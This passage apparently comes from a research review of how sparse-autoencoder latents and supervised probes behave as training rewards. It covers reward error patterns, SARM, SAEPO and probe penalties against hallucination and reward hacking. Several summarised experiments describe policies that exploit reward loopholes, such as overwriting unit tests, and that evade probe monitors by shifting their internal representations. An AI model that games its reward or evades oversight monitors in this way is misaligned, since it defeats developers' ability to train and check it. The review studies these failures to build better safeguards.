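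The asymmetry also appears in training experiments that did not use latents or probes. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on arithmetic with deliberately corrupted rewards. They held the total error constant and varied how much of it was over-reward. The model's final performance was better when more of the error was under-reward. They explain that under-reward only weakens the push towards correct answers, while over-reward also pushes the model towards incorrect ones.

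In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared many kinds of reward error by training models on long sums of decimal numbers. A program could check every answer, so they knew the true reward and could corrupt it in controlled ways. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly after training.

| Error in the reward | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
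|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

They call wrongly accepted answers false positives. For a readout used as a penalty, the equivalent error is a miss.

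### Predictable errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* also shows how poorly a reward's initial error rate predicts the outcome of training. In one experiment, the reward accepted wrong answers close to the correct one, either above or below it. Egashira and colleagues then halved this range by accepting only errors on one side. The new reward had a lower initial error rate, but training ended worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the model learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

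*Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarises much of the effect of random errors with a single number, $J$, which is one minus the rate of wrongly accepted answers minus the rate of wrongly rejected ones. Random errors multiply the average difference in reward between good and bad answers by $J$, so if $J$ is positive, training should still go in the right direction, only more slowly. In the penalty example, $J$ is 0.9 whether the misses are random or always of the same kind, but invented claims remain in 4.8% of answers in the first case and 17.7% in the second.

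*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards and also concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, and the worst outcomes come from over-rewards that the policy can learn to trigger. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model and most of the tasks were mathematical.

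Absorption produces predictable misses. A latent that doesn't activate on "short" will miss it again next time, and the same applies to a whole subtype such as invented court cases. If the absorption rates measured for letters and word families carry over to concepts like falsehood, they are high enough for such gaps to matter.

A supervised probe doesn't err at random either, since with fixed weights and a frozen model it gives the same text the same score every time. The formula treats each answer separately, so at the optimum the policy would fully exploit even misses scattered over unrelated answers. In real training, however, the policy learns from a small sample of answers and generalises to similar ones. If the missed answers have nothing in common, it can't learn to produce more of them, and the errors act much like random noise. The policy can learn to exploit errors that share a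 learnable pattern, such as those that absorption causes in latents or those of a probe that relies on dates or question marks.

### Whether a gap on one word is too narrow

A defender of latents could reply that a policy can't build a whole pattern of bad behaviour on the word "short". The calculation partly supports this. The table shows how small $\beta$ must be before invented claims return to their original 20% when the missed kind makes up a smaller share of the starting policy's answers.

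| Missed kind, share of all answers (illustrative) | β at which invented claims return to 20% |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.23 |
| 0.2% | 0.11 |
| 0.02% | 0.07 |

A gap a hundred times narrower needs a $\beta$ about three times smaller. A narrow gap therefore protects against weak optimisation but much less against strong. In real training, the policy must also sample an answer in the gap before the reward can reinforce it. Egashira and colleagues generated 256 answers per training step, so a kind of answer with a share of 0.02% would appear about once in 20 steps.

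Their experiments offer evidence on both sides. When "python" was the rewarded word, the models changed their whole answers. They wrote Python-like code, made up its output and gave that as the answer. When the word was "Certainly", they mostly added it at the start and kept reasoning as before, which did less harm.

Other triggers had little effect. When the phrase "let me verify" earned the reward, the model used it less over time and did about as well as with a correct reward. The phrase was fairly rare at the start, and answers that contained it were worse than average, so the reward for correct answers discouraged it. An instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so the false reward never reinforced it. When "python" earned the false reward only half the time, the models did not exploit it either, presumably because a correct answer always earned the reward and the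 trigger did not.

Unit tests with gaps behave similarly. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a real test suite's errors persist on particular tasks, unlike the random flips in most studies of noise. Persistent errors are not necessarily harmful, though. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which faulty tests raised the reward during training but left accuracy on new problems unchanged, and the share of solutions wrongly accepted did not grow over 800 steps.

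The analogy between a trigger word and an absorbed word is also loose. In the arithmetic experiments, one word excused the entire answer. An absorbed word stops the general latent from firing only where the word's own latent fires, so a reward computed over the whole answer may still pick up the general latent elsewhere. Suppose an invented claim gives the general latent three chances to fire, and it misses each with a probability of 10%. If the misses are independent, it misses all three only 0.1% of the time. But if the latent fails across a whole subject, such as court cases, the misses will tend to occur together and the extra chances will help little.

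A gap on one word is therefore probably too narrow to matter when the readout covers a long answer. Gaps are more worrying when the reward depends on a single token, when many absorbed words belong to the same subject, or when the gap covers a whole way of misleading people.

### Combining readouts

A second readout helps if it catches what the first one misses. In the penalty example, suppose the reward subtracts 1 when either readout fires, and the second misses a tenth of what the first misses. The missed kind then shrinks from 2% to 0.2% of the starting answers, and invented claims end at about 4.9% instead of 17.7%. If the second readout misses half of what the first misses, the result is 11.1%, and if it misses all of it, the result stays at 17.7%. The second readout's overall recall is a poor guide to which case applies.

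A bonus should require both readouts to fire. If the second readout fires on all the real checks that the first detects, but on only a tenth of the empty claims to have checked, precision after training is 86% instead of 38%. A penalty that applies when either readout fires has the false alarms of both, and a bonus that requires both has the misses of both. Given the asymmetry, these extra errors are usually worth accepting.

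Different readouts can make many of the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models, used as judges, were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Two latents from the same SAE may both fail to fire when a more specific latent fires. A latent and a supervised probe might share fewer errors, because their errors have different causes, but both can respond to the same correlate. Tan and colleagues studied a different setting, where models reward themselves for agreeing with the most common answer. Pooling the answers of several models improved results by 6.2% over the best single-model method.

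A combination of readouts can still fail under stronger optimisation. With $\beta = 0.1$, the pair that left invented claims in 4.9% of answers would leave them in 27%, more than at the start. Occasional correct rewards have a similar limit. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty reward with the correct one every tenth step, the milder failures were mostly repaired, but preventing collapse with "python" took a correct reward every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to give correct answers alongside it.

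## Training experiments that used dictionary latents as rewards

A limited search of the literature found no study that trains a language model using one latent's activation directly as the reward. Of the three closest studies, one builds a reward model from latents, another uses latents to distribute a reward that comes from elsewhere, and the third uses latents to choose a robot's movements.

### A reward model built from latents

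An ordinary reward model is a language model that outputs a single score for an answer, trained on pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced SARM, which instead computes the score as a weighted sum of latents.

They first trained TopK SAEs on the middle layer of Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using about a billion tokens of web text. The SAEs saw only the activation at the last token of each text sequence, because the researchers wanted latents for the meaning of a whole passage. They then removed the layers above the SAE and computed the reward as

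$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ at the last token of the answer and $w_i$ is its weight. Training on about 80,000 preference pairs minimised

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

which is small when the preferred answer scores much higher ($\sigma$ is the logistic function used in a probe). The SAE's encoder stayed fixed at this stage, but the weights and all the layers below the encoder changed.

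SARM is therefore closer to a supervised probe than to a single latent used as a reward, because labels set the weights. Training could also change the layers below the encoder so that a latent fires on whatever predicts preference, in which case it may not keep the meaning it had in the original model. Zhang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by naming each latent based on the texts that activated it in the finished reward model.

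| Description of the latent | Weight × 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.0 |
| General advice | +7.6 |
| Ethical considerations | +7.1 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.3 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.8 |

The signs are sensible, but the example texts fit the descriptions less well. The "ethical considerations" latent fires on a closing line that invites further questions, and the "general advice" latent fires on an answer that ends with "Happy reading!" The same sentence about making a program easier to maintain appears under both "general advice" and "calculations and programming". A policy trained on this reward might therefore earn more reward by ending every answer politely, especially since SARM reads only the last token. Polite endings would then be a cue based on form, like the boxed answers in the study by Nagilla and colleagues.

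A person can also edit the reward by changing a latent's weight. Zhang and colleagues chose the latent most strongly associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards rose for the preferred answers to safety prompts, while the distribution of rewards for all other answers hardly changed. The edit therefore mostly affected the intended group, but the result doesn't show how many safe answers it missed. The other answers also included both unsafe answers and answers to unrelated prompts, so their combined distribution could hide a change among the unsafe ones.

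The larger SARM scored higher than every other model compared on RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models prefer the better answer. Those models included GPT-4.1 and a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The closest match among the ordinary reward models is Skywork-Llama-8B, whose developers also made SARM's preference data.

| RewardBench 2 score | SARM, 4.3 billion parameters | Skywork, 7.5 billion parameters |
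|---|---|---|
| Overall | 73.6 | 71.8 |
| Factuality | 68.5 | 69.7 |
| Precise instructions | 42.5 | 40.6 |
| Mathematics | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| Safety | 91.3 | 94.2 |
| Focus | 96.0 | 94.1 |
| Ties (several acceptable answers) | 79.6 | 71.7 |

More than two thirds of SARM's overall lead comes from the last row. SARM did worse on factuality and safety, the categories closest to the concepts people most want a latent to detect. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the SAE, because it includes no ordinary reward model built from the same layers with the same training. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, the overall score fell to 68.4, so the trained encoder helped, but a random one was enough for most of the score.

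The experiments did not measure absorption, and the benchmark would be a poor way to detect it. If the latent for harmful advice does not fire on advice about card theft because a more specific latent fires instead, training can give the specific latent its own negative weight, and the benchmark score may not fall. Editing would still be less effective, because doubling the general latent's weight would not affect advice about card theft. In the version based on the smaller Llama model, changing the number of active latents from 48 to 240 moved the overall score by less than one point, although sparsity affects absorption in several of the earlier measurements.

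Zhang and colleagues describe SARM's "alignment performance" as superior, but they mean its performance on the benchmark. They report no policy trained on SARM's reward, so the study doesn't show what happens to the reward's errors under optimisation.

### Sharing out credit between tokens

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did train policies in *SAEPO*, though latents play a more limited part there. They start from a weakness of training on mathematics and code. A program checks the final answer, and algorithms such as GRPO then give every token in the response the same credit, including wrong steps in a correct response and good steps in a wrong one.

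GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, here eight, and turns each reward $r$ into an advantage:

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation of } r}$$

Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. SAEPO adjusts the advantage of each token in four steps:

1. Divide the group into correct and incorrect answers, using the outside check.
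2. Run the activation at every token through a frozen SAE to get its list of latent values.
3. Compare each token's latent values with those of the tokens in every other answer, giving most weight to the closest matches. Average the similarity over correct answers, subtract the average over incorrect ones, and reduce the result if the group is very unbalanced.
4. Standardise these scores over the training batch and add them to the advantage with a weight of 2.

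A token therefore gains credit if similar tokens are more common in correct answers than in incorrect ones. If the eight answers are all correct or all incorrect, the SAE contributes nothing.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests and two coding tests, in percent. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that limits updates according to the probability of the whole answer.

| Model and algorithm | Mathematics: original | Mathematics: with SAEPO | Code: original | Code: with SAEPO |
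|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, GRPO | 35.6 | 38.7 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, GSPO | 36.6 | 39.6 | 7.7 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, GRPO | 48.4 | 50.0 | 12.1 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSPO | 47.7 | 50.2 | 13.0 | 16.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B, GRPO | 35.3 | 41.9 | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B, GSPO | 41.7 | 43.1 | 10.2 | 12.1 |

The average rose in every comparison. Some of the tests are small, and nearly half of the first row's gain in mathematics comes from seven more correct answers on an 83-problem test. But when Zhao and colleagues repeated that comparison with three random seeds, SAEPO still averaged 39.3% to GRPO's 36.0%, with standard deviations of about half a point.

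The latents also seem to improve results more than raw activations do. On the smallest model, replacing latent values with the original activations reduced the average mathematics score from 38.7% to 36.5%. In another test, the researchers trained three encoders, each with 65,536 outputs, on the model's own mathematical answers and used each in turn to compare tokens.

| Encoder used to compare tokens | Average accuracy in mathematics |
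|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 40.1% |
| Autoencoder without the sparsity constraint | 38.5% |
| Network trained to predict whether the answer is correct | 35.4% |

The last row comes closest to comparing latents with a supervised probe, and the supervised encoder did no better than GRPO alone. But the experiment used both encoders only to determine which tokens counted as similar, not to supply the reward, and it never used the supervised network's prediction as a score. A network trained to predict the outcome may also discard information that distinguishes one step of an answer from another, which would make it bad at judging similarity without making its prediction a bad reward.

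### Why errors in latents may do less harm in SAEPO

SAEPO compares all latent values at once and does not depend on any latent detecting a named concept, so a gap matters only if it changes which tokens look similar. In the earlier example of words that start with S, suppose each word has a general feature and some also have a word-specific one, all of equal strength. The table gives the cosine similarity between the latent values of two tokens.

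| Tokens compared (illustrative) | Faithful code | Absorbing code |
|---|---|---|
| The same word twice | 1 | 1 |
| Two words, each with its own latent | 0.5 | 0 |
| One word with its own latent, one without | 0.71 | 0 |

Absorption hides the relation between different words but doesn't affect repetitions of the same word. Answers to the same question usually share many words, so a token will often still have a match.

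False alarms also tend to cancel out. If a latent fires on a formatting mark that is equally common in correct and incorrect answers, it raises both averages and leaves their difference unchanged. Zhao and colleagues similarly prove that an error has no effect on the expected update if it is the same for every possible next token at a given point in the answer. An error that favours one continuation over another does not cancel out.

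The outside check also limits how far the policy can exploit a feature that only correlates with correctness. Suppose "let me double-check" is at first more common in correct answers, so SAEPO rewards it. If the policy then writes the phrase in every answer, the phrase becomes equally common in correct and incorrect ones, and SAEPO stops rewarding it, whereas a bonus based on a fixed latent would keep doing so.

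This protection is limited because the adjustment can outweigh the outside reward on a single token. If three of eight answers are correct, GRPO gives each token in an incorrect answer an advantage of about −0.77. A token whose SAE score is one standard deviation above average gains 2, so training reinforces it despite the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues intend this to reward good steps in failed answers, but a latent's error can reinforce bad steps in the same way. When they doubled the weight on the SAE scores, average accuracy fell to 35.8%, close to that of GRPO alone. Reversing the sign of the scores reduced it to 25.5%, so a sufficiently wrong signal lowers accuracy even when the outside reward remains.

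Some evidence suggests that the scores follow correctness. Zhao and colleagues had a language model insert single errors into 304 reasoning steps and repair errors in 120 others. The scores of the edited tokens fell by 0.58 standard deviations after an inserted error and rose by 0.16 after a repair. But the highest-scoring latents mostly responded to topical words, such as "volume" in geometry problems, and the lowest-scoring ones mostly responded to words such as "if" and "so". Good reasoning tends to stay on topic, but bad reasoning can too, and a sound argument may need the word "if".

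The study did not measure absorption. Its SAEs averaged only 8 or 16 active latents per token, far below the estimate of around 200 for Gemma 2 2B, so absorption and mixed latents are likely. If they are present, the gains show that this use of a dictionary can work despite them.

### Choosing a robot's movements by latent reward

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a report for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests latents more directly as rewards but trains no policy. It studies Octo-Base, a model that controls a simulated robot by generating short sequences of movements. Some latents tracked the task and its phases, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. The researchers used reranking, which means they generated several possible sequences at a time and carried out the one with the highest latent reward.

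| Method | Successful episodes out of four |
|---|---|
| Octo's usual procedure | 4 |
| The researchers' own sampler, without reranking | 3 |
| Reranking by latent reward | 1 |
| Reranking by random features | 1 |
| Choosing a sequence at random | 1 |

Reranking produced much higher latent rewards than random choice, but it did not produce more successes. The researchers conclude that a latent can be useful for diagnosis and easy to optimise without being a good reward.

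With only four episodes, a method that succeeds once could have a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 81% (95% confidence interval). The researchers' own sampler is probably a fairer baseline than Octo's usual procedure, because reranking also departs from that procedure. If the sampler and reranking by latents were equally good, four successes in their eight episodes would still split 3 to 1 or better in the sampler's favour 24% of the time. A much higher latent reward brought no visible benefit, but the results don't show that the latents caused the failures, since random choices did just as badly.

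The report's abstract doesn't mention absorption. It is a possible cause, but latents that merely accompany success would produce the same pattern.

### The missing comparison

The search also found no experiment that compares a latent with a supervised probe as the reward on the same task. This is the central gap in the evidence. Zhao and colleagues list other methods that use SAEs in reward models or to constrain training, but describe none that rewards a single latent's activation.

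A direct test would train copies of one policy to avoid invented claims, one with a latent as the penalty and another with a probe. Before training, the researchers would measure how often each readout misses each kind of invention, such as false dates or court cases. After training at several strengths of the KL penalty, they would check the policies' claims independently. If absorption causes the harm predicted by the calculation, the inventions that remain after training with the latent should be concentrated in the kinds it missed before training. If they are spread evenly, some other error matters more. Without such a test, researchers can only infer from classification errors how latents and probes differ in safety as rewards.

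### Thresholds and graded scores

A probe's score changes smoothly with $w \cdot x + b$, while a latent's value is zero whenever this sum is negative. In JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, the value is sometimes zero even when the sum is positive.

The difference affects what a policy can learn from answers that only partly show the desired behaviour. Suppose a latent and a probe with the same $w$ and $b$ are each used to reward checking a calculation, and four answers come progressively closer to the threshold without reaching it.

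| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w \cdot x + b$ | −3 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Latent's value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probe's score | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| GRPO advantage from the latent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO advantage from the probe | −1.21 | −0.65 | +0.51 | +1.36 |

The latent provides no training signal on these answers, while the probe scores the fourth highest. If a latent fires on 1% of answers, it fires on none of the answers in about 92% of groups of eight, and absorption makes such groups more common.

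Partial credit helps only if the differences in score reflect the concept. If none of the four answers contains any checking and the probe is responding to a phrase such as "let me see", GRPO still scales the small differences in the probe's scores up to full-sized advantages, so a latent that does not fire on any of the answers would be safer.

When a latent is used as a penalty, the policy can avoid the penalty by pushing the latent just below its threshold. An answer that lowers $w \cdot x + b$ from 0.5 to −0.1 removes the latent's penalty entirely, but reduces a probe's penalty only from 0.62 to 0.48. Once the latent is inactive, its penalty no longer pushes the policy away from the bad behaviour.

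Thresholds also block gradients, the derivatives that training uses to change a network's weights. This doesn't matter in GRPO, which uses the reward only as a number and never differentiates it, but it does in SARM, where gradients must pass through the latents. If a latent for harmful advice is inactive on both answers in a preference pair, that pair can't change the latent's weight or affect the layers below through that latent. Preference data can therefore train SARM to use other latents for the missed cases, but can't directly correct the inactive one.

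### When training moves the model away from its dictionary

An SAE describes the activations of the model it was trained on. If further training changes the model's activations, a fixed encoder's latents may fire on different things or stop firing, even when the text is the same.

Zhao and colleagues checked this by running the same texts through Qwen3 1.7B before and after reinforcement learning. They measured the cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions, and counted how many of the 1,000 most frequently active latents stayed in the top 1,000.

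| Task | Model | Reconstruction similarity | Top latents retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Before training | 0.957 | |
| | After GRPO with SAEPO | 0.932 | 94.3% |
| | After GSPO with SAEPO | 0.940 | 94.8% |
| Code | Before training | 0.952 | |
| | After GRPO with SAEPO | 0.945 | 96.6% |
| | After GSPO with SAEPO | 0.949 | 97.1% |

They conclude that the SAE remains usable, which is reasonable for a method that compares many latents at once. But the loss is larger than it looks from the cosine similarity. The square of the cosine similarity is roughly the share of an activation's squared length that lies along its reconstruction, so the share outside the reconstruction grew from about 8% to 13% after GRPO on mathematics.

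The results are also less reassuring for a reward based on one latent. The 1,000 most active latents are about 1.5% of the 65,536 in this SAE, and a latent for deception would probably fire less often than these. A latent can remain among the most active while firing on different tokens. The measurements cover 250 training steps with a KL penalty, and longer training or a weaker penalty could change the activations more. For the two larger models, similarity was only 0.80 and 0.85 before training, and the study gives no figures for after training.

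Training SARM on preferences changes the layers below the frozen encoder, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well the SAE still fitted them. The descriptions written after training apply to the finished reward model, but would need checking again if someone trained it further.

A probe fitted to the starting model has the same problem, because its weights are also fixed, but researchers can refit it directly with new labelled answers. They can use the same labels to find a latent's new misses and adjust its threshold, but any other change to when it fires requires retraining the encoder, and the retrained dictionary may have no equivalent latent. Running the answers through a frozen copy of the starting model avoids this drift for both, but the copy must then process kinds of answers that the starting model seldom wrote.

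## Training experiments that used supervised probes as rewards

Several experiments have used supervised probes as rewards to train language models. The results range from fewer false claims to a collapse in accuracy. They depend on how closely the probe's training data match the task, what else the model is rewarded for, and how the probe's score is factored into the reward.

### Labelling five million claims

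Prasad and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, on invented facts. They work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, so they have a commercial interest in a favourable result.

The researchers started with 20,040 training questions from LongFact++, which call for long, factual answers on biography, science, medicine, law and other subjects. Gemma 3 12B wrote four answers to each question. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracted the checkable claims from these answers and checked each one twice with web search. The researchers treated a claim as undecided if the two checks disagreed. Of about 5 million claims, sources supported 65.5% and did not support 22.9%, and the rest were undecided. An average answer contained 65 claims, including 15 unsupported ones, which the researchers count as hallucinations.

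They then asked Gemma to reconsider each unsupported claim and either stand by it, correct it or retract it. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 14.7% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69.4% of the retractions withdrew the right part of the claim. The researchers used all these labels to train four probes on Gemma's activations.

| Probe | What it predicts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
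| Locating | which tokens belong to the same checkable claim | 0.88 |
| Classifying | whether the claim is unsupported | 0.94 |
| Correction | whether a correction fixes the error without adding another | 0.88 |
| Retraction | whether a retraction withdraws the right error | 0.88 |

The locating probe is a small four-layer transformer. The other three probes are attention probes, which also learn which tokens to read. All four probes are therefore more flexible than a linear probe on a single token, and much more flexible than a single latent.

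### Rewards for second thoughts

During reinforcement learning, the locating and classifying probes flagged doubtful claims in the policy's new answers. The policy then wrote 32 attempts to deal with each flagged claim. The starting model checked whether each attempt was readable and specific, and the correction or retraction probe scored those that passed. Corrections could receive higher rewards than retractions, which are easier to learn.

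The reward applied only to these second thoughts, not to the original answers. Training therefore put little direct pressure on the policy to write falsehoods that the classifying probe misses, and the probe's recall on the policy's ordinary answers was about the same before training (62%) and after (61%). If the trained policy makes fewer false claims in its first drafts, it is because what it learned from correcting itself carried over to ordinary writing.

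The classifying probe's false alarms had a clearer effect. An attempt that stood by a flagged claim received no reward, even if the claim was true. Before training, the policy stood by 29% to 43% of the true claims the probe had flagged, depending on the random seed. After training, it stood by fewer than 1%. The probe flagged about 1.3 true claims and 9.6 false ones per answer, so the policy learned to withdraw or alter roughly one true claim for every seven or eight false ones it reconsidered.

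### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues report a 58% fall in hallucinations on 999 held-out questions. Most of this fall requires the probes to keep running after training. In the full system, the probes monitor each answer as the model writes it. When they flag a claim, the model generates 32 possible responses, and the system inserts one of the best-scoring ones into the answer before the model continues.

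The paper's detailed results allow the fall to be expressed in claims per answer.

| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Share of the fall, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no probes | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, no probes | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model, with corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 |
| After subtracting the errors that these insertions resolve | 7.4 | 13 |

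In the last row, a false claim counts as resolved if the answer later retracts it, even though the claim still appears in the answer. True claims that the model wrongly withdrew count as new errors, which makes the figure more conservative.

The 35 points are also only partly due to training. The untrained starting model cut hallucinations by 31% when it ran with the same probes and insertions. In the same setup, with one response per flagged claim instead of 32, the trained model cut them by about 57%. Training therefore added about 25 points to the reduction when the model ran with the probes and insertions, and 10 points when it ran alone.

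Training made the policy much better at handling flagged errors. With a single attempt and no insertions, it fixed 17% of correctly flagged hallucinations and properly retracted 36%, up from 4% and 13%. Gemini made these judgements, so the policy had not simply learned to write text that scores well on the probes. But Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes. If it consistently labels some kind of false claim as true, the probes will have learned the same mistake and the final evaluation will miss it. The researchers checked labels by hand, which should catch obvious errors but is less likely to catch errors in claims that are hard to look up.

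The policy's answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not reduce its errors by saying less. Gemini preferred its answers to the starting model's 50.9% of the time. Most benchmark scores stayed within about a point, though the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken insertion disrupted the rest of the text. In one answer to a question about a court case, the model retracted its claim that the case existed, then alternated between discussing the case and denying any knowledge of it.

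For this task, the probes also worked better than Gemma's own written grades. When the researchers chose the best of 256 attempts by the starting model, selecting by probe score resolved 34% of flagged hallucinations, and selecting by Gemma's grades resolved 22%. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on Gemma's grades hallucinated more than it had before training.

### Reading a frozen copy

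Prasad and colleagues computed every reward on a frozen copy of the starting model. The policy wrote an attempt, the copy processed the same text, and the probe read the copy's activations. If $h_0(y)$ stands for the copy's activations on a text $y$, $h_\theta(y)$ for the policy's own, and $g$ for the probe, the two possible rewards are

$$R_{\text{frozen}}(y) = g(h_0(y)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{own}}(y) = g(h_\theta(y))$$

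When the probe reads a frozen copy of the policy, each text gets the same score throughout training, so the policy can raise its reward only by changing what it writes. If the probe reads the policy's own activations instead, training can raise the score of an unchanged text by changing how the policy represents it. The policy might then keep writing false claims that the probe no longer detects.

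Even when the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, the policy can still find texts whose representations the probe misjudges, and the earlier calculation on predictable errors applies fully to these texts. Prasad and colleagues argue that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations in their experiment. They also acknowledge that the policy might learn to evade the probe under further optimisation, and that this needs more work.

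The main drawback is that a second copy of the model has to process every answer. The copy turned out to be unnecessary at test time. Using the probes to choose among 32 attempts resolved about 55% of correctly flagged hallucinations, whether the probes read the trained policy's activations or the copy's. Training had therefore hardly changed what the probes read, at least over 360 steps with a KL penalty.

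### Probe penalties against reward hacking

Many developers would prefer not to run a second copy, and a probe can instead read the policy's activations while the policy generates text. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this setup on Qwen3-4B. They built three tasks whose rewards have loopholes.

| Task | Intended behaviour | Loophole |
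|---|---|---|
| Coding | solve the problem and pass its tests | the answer can replace the tests |
| Medical chat | agree with a physician's answer | agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion earns half the reward |
| Biography | write a detailed, accurate paragraph | added detail can earn more than false facts cost |

Each experiment used ten random seeds. Without any safeguard, the policy learned to exploit the loophole in all ten coding runs. Further runs subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever an attention probe fired. The probe was trained on related data from outside the task and set to flag 5% of harmless answers in its validation data. Most coding runs still ended in reward hacking, and the policies solved slightly fewer problems than the starting model. In these runs, policies first exploited errors that the probe already made, and later shifted their internal representations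 as well. A penalty from a language model judge also failed in most runs.

Wong and colleagues compared these monitors with simulated ones, made by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors that were 90% or 70% accurate suppressed reward hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. This is direct evidence that the pattern of a readout's errors can matter more than their number.

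The rewards in the coding task help to explain it. A successful hack earned 3.5 points, and the penalty was 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns $3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$ on average. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time when hacking usually began, and after occasional false alarms it earned about 1.25. Honest attempts therefore paid better. But a type of hack that a real probe always misses would earn the full 3.5, however accurate the probe is on other answers. (By the same arithmetic, hacking should still have paid with a 70% monitor, which earns a hack 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65. That this monitor nevertheless did no worse than the real ones shows how little protection those gave.)

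### Probes trained on the behaviour itself

A probe trained on examples from the coding task did much better. Wong and colleagues trained it on answers from the first three runs without safeguards and used it as a penalty. It suppressed reward hacking when they repeated those three runs and in seven runs with new seeds, though in the new runs the policy's activations drifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores. The method also requires someone to let the policy learn the hack and then label the results, which is easier when a program can recognise the hack than when the behaviour is deception.

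Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed hacking more, but they could also dominate the reward. With the largest penalty, which was proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs deteriorated until the policy gave only wrong answers. Wong and colleagues also tried dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. The policy's representations then stayed stable, but hacks that the probe missed remained in the training data and were still rewarded.

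They applied these lessons to the other two tasks by lowering the probe's threshold, replacing some hard problems with easier ones and dropping flagged answers. Easier problems help because honest attempts succeed more often. In the coding task, using easier problems reduced the share of unmonitored runs that hacked from 100% to 60%. In medical chat, the simple penalty had not helped, but the redesigned version reduced agreement with wrong suggestions by 22.4 points, about to the level of a policy trained without the loophole, while accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

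In the biography task, the redesigned probe reduced hacking by only 9 points, and two of the changes made the results slightly worse. The probe had detected 68% of the hallucinations in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the policy learned to invent facts. A redesigned version with a stronger language model as the judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points, almost eliminating it, so the loophole could be policed and the failure was specific to this probe.

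### Why two experiments on invented facts ended differently

Prasad et al. and Wong et al. both used attention probes against invented facts, but their experiments differed in almost every other respect and had very different results.

| | Prasad and colleagues | Wong and colleagues, biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-4B |
| Probe's training data | the starting model's own claims and corrections | related data from outside the task |
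| Text that earned the reward | attempts to repair a flagged claim | the whole biography |
| Activations read | frozen copy | the policy's own |
| Other rewards | readable and specific repairs | detail, accuracy and quality |

No experiment changes these factors one at a time, so we can't credit the result to the frozen copy alone. The last row may matter as much. In the biography task, a false fact could raise the score for detail, so the policy gained whenever the probe missed one. Prasad and colleagues did not reward the policy for inventing anything in its original answers. An invented correction could still have earned a high reward if the correction probe had misjudged it. But that probe had learned from nearly half a million graded corrections, most of them failures, so it had seen many examples of the errors that training might otherwise have encouraged.

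### Pairs of answers chosen by a probe

A probe can also be used to select training data instead of scoring the policy's new answers. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) tested this on a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 without safety training. Wehner and Fritz trained a linear probe on 500 of the model's replies to toxic comments, labelled by a text classifier. The model then wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments, and they used the probe to pick the least and most toxic of each five. Finally, they trained the model to prefer the less toxic reply in each pair using direct preference optimization, which doesn't require a separate reward model.

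| Source of the preferences | Toxic replies to 100 test comments |
|---|---|
| No training | 23 |
| One probe | 14 |
| Average of ten probes | 15 |
| Text classifier | 11 |

The probe also remained accurate, with an AUC of 0.977 after training. The setting is favourable because the probe scored only replies from the starting model, the same kind it had been trained on. It never scored the policy's later replies, so training could not repeatedly exploit and reinforce new mistakes by the probe. Biases in the probe's original choices could still affect the result.

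The study used one random seed, and with 100 test comments, even the fall from 23 to 14 is only suggestive. The text classifier that labelled the probe's data also judged the final replies. This gives the policy trained on the classifier's preferences an advantage and could hide mistakes they share.

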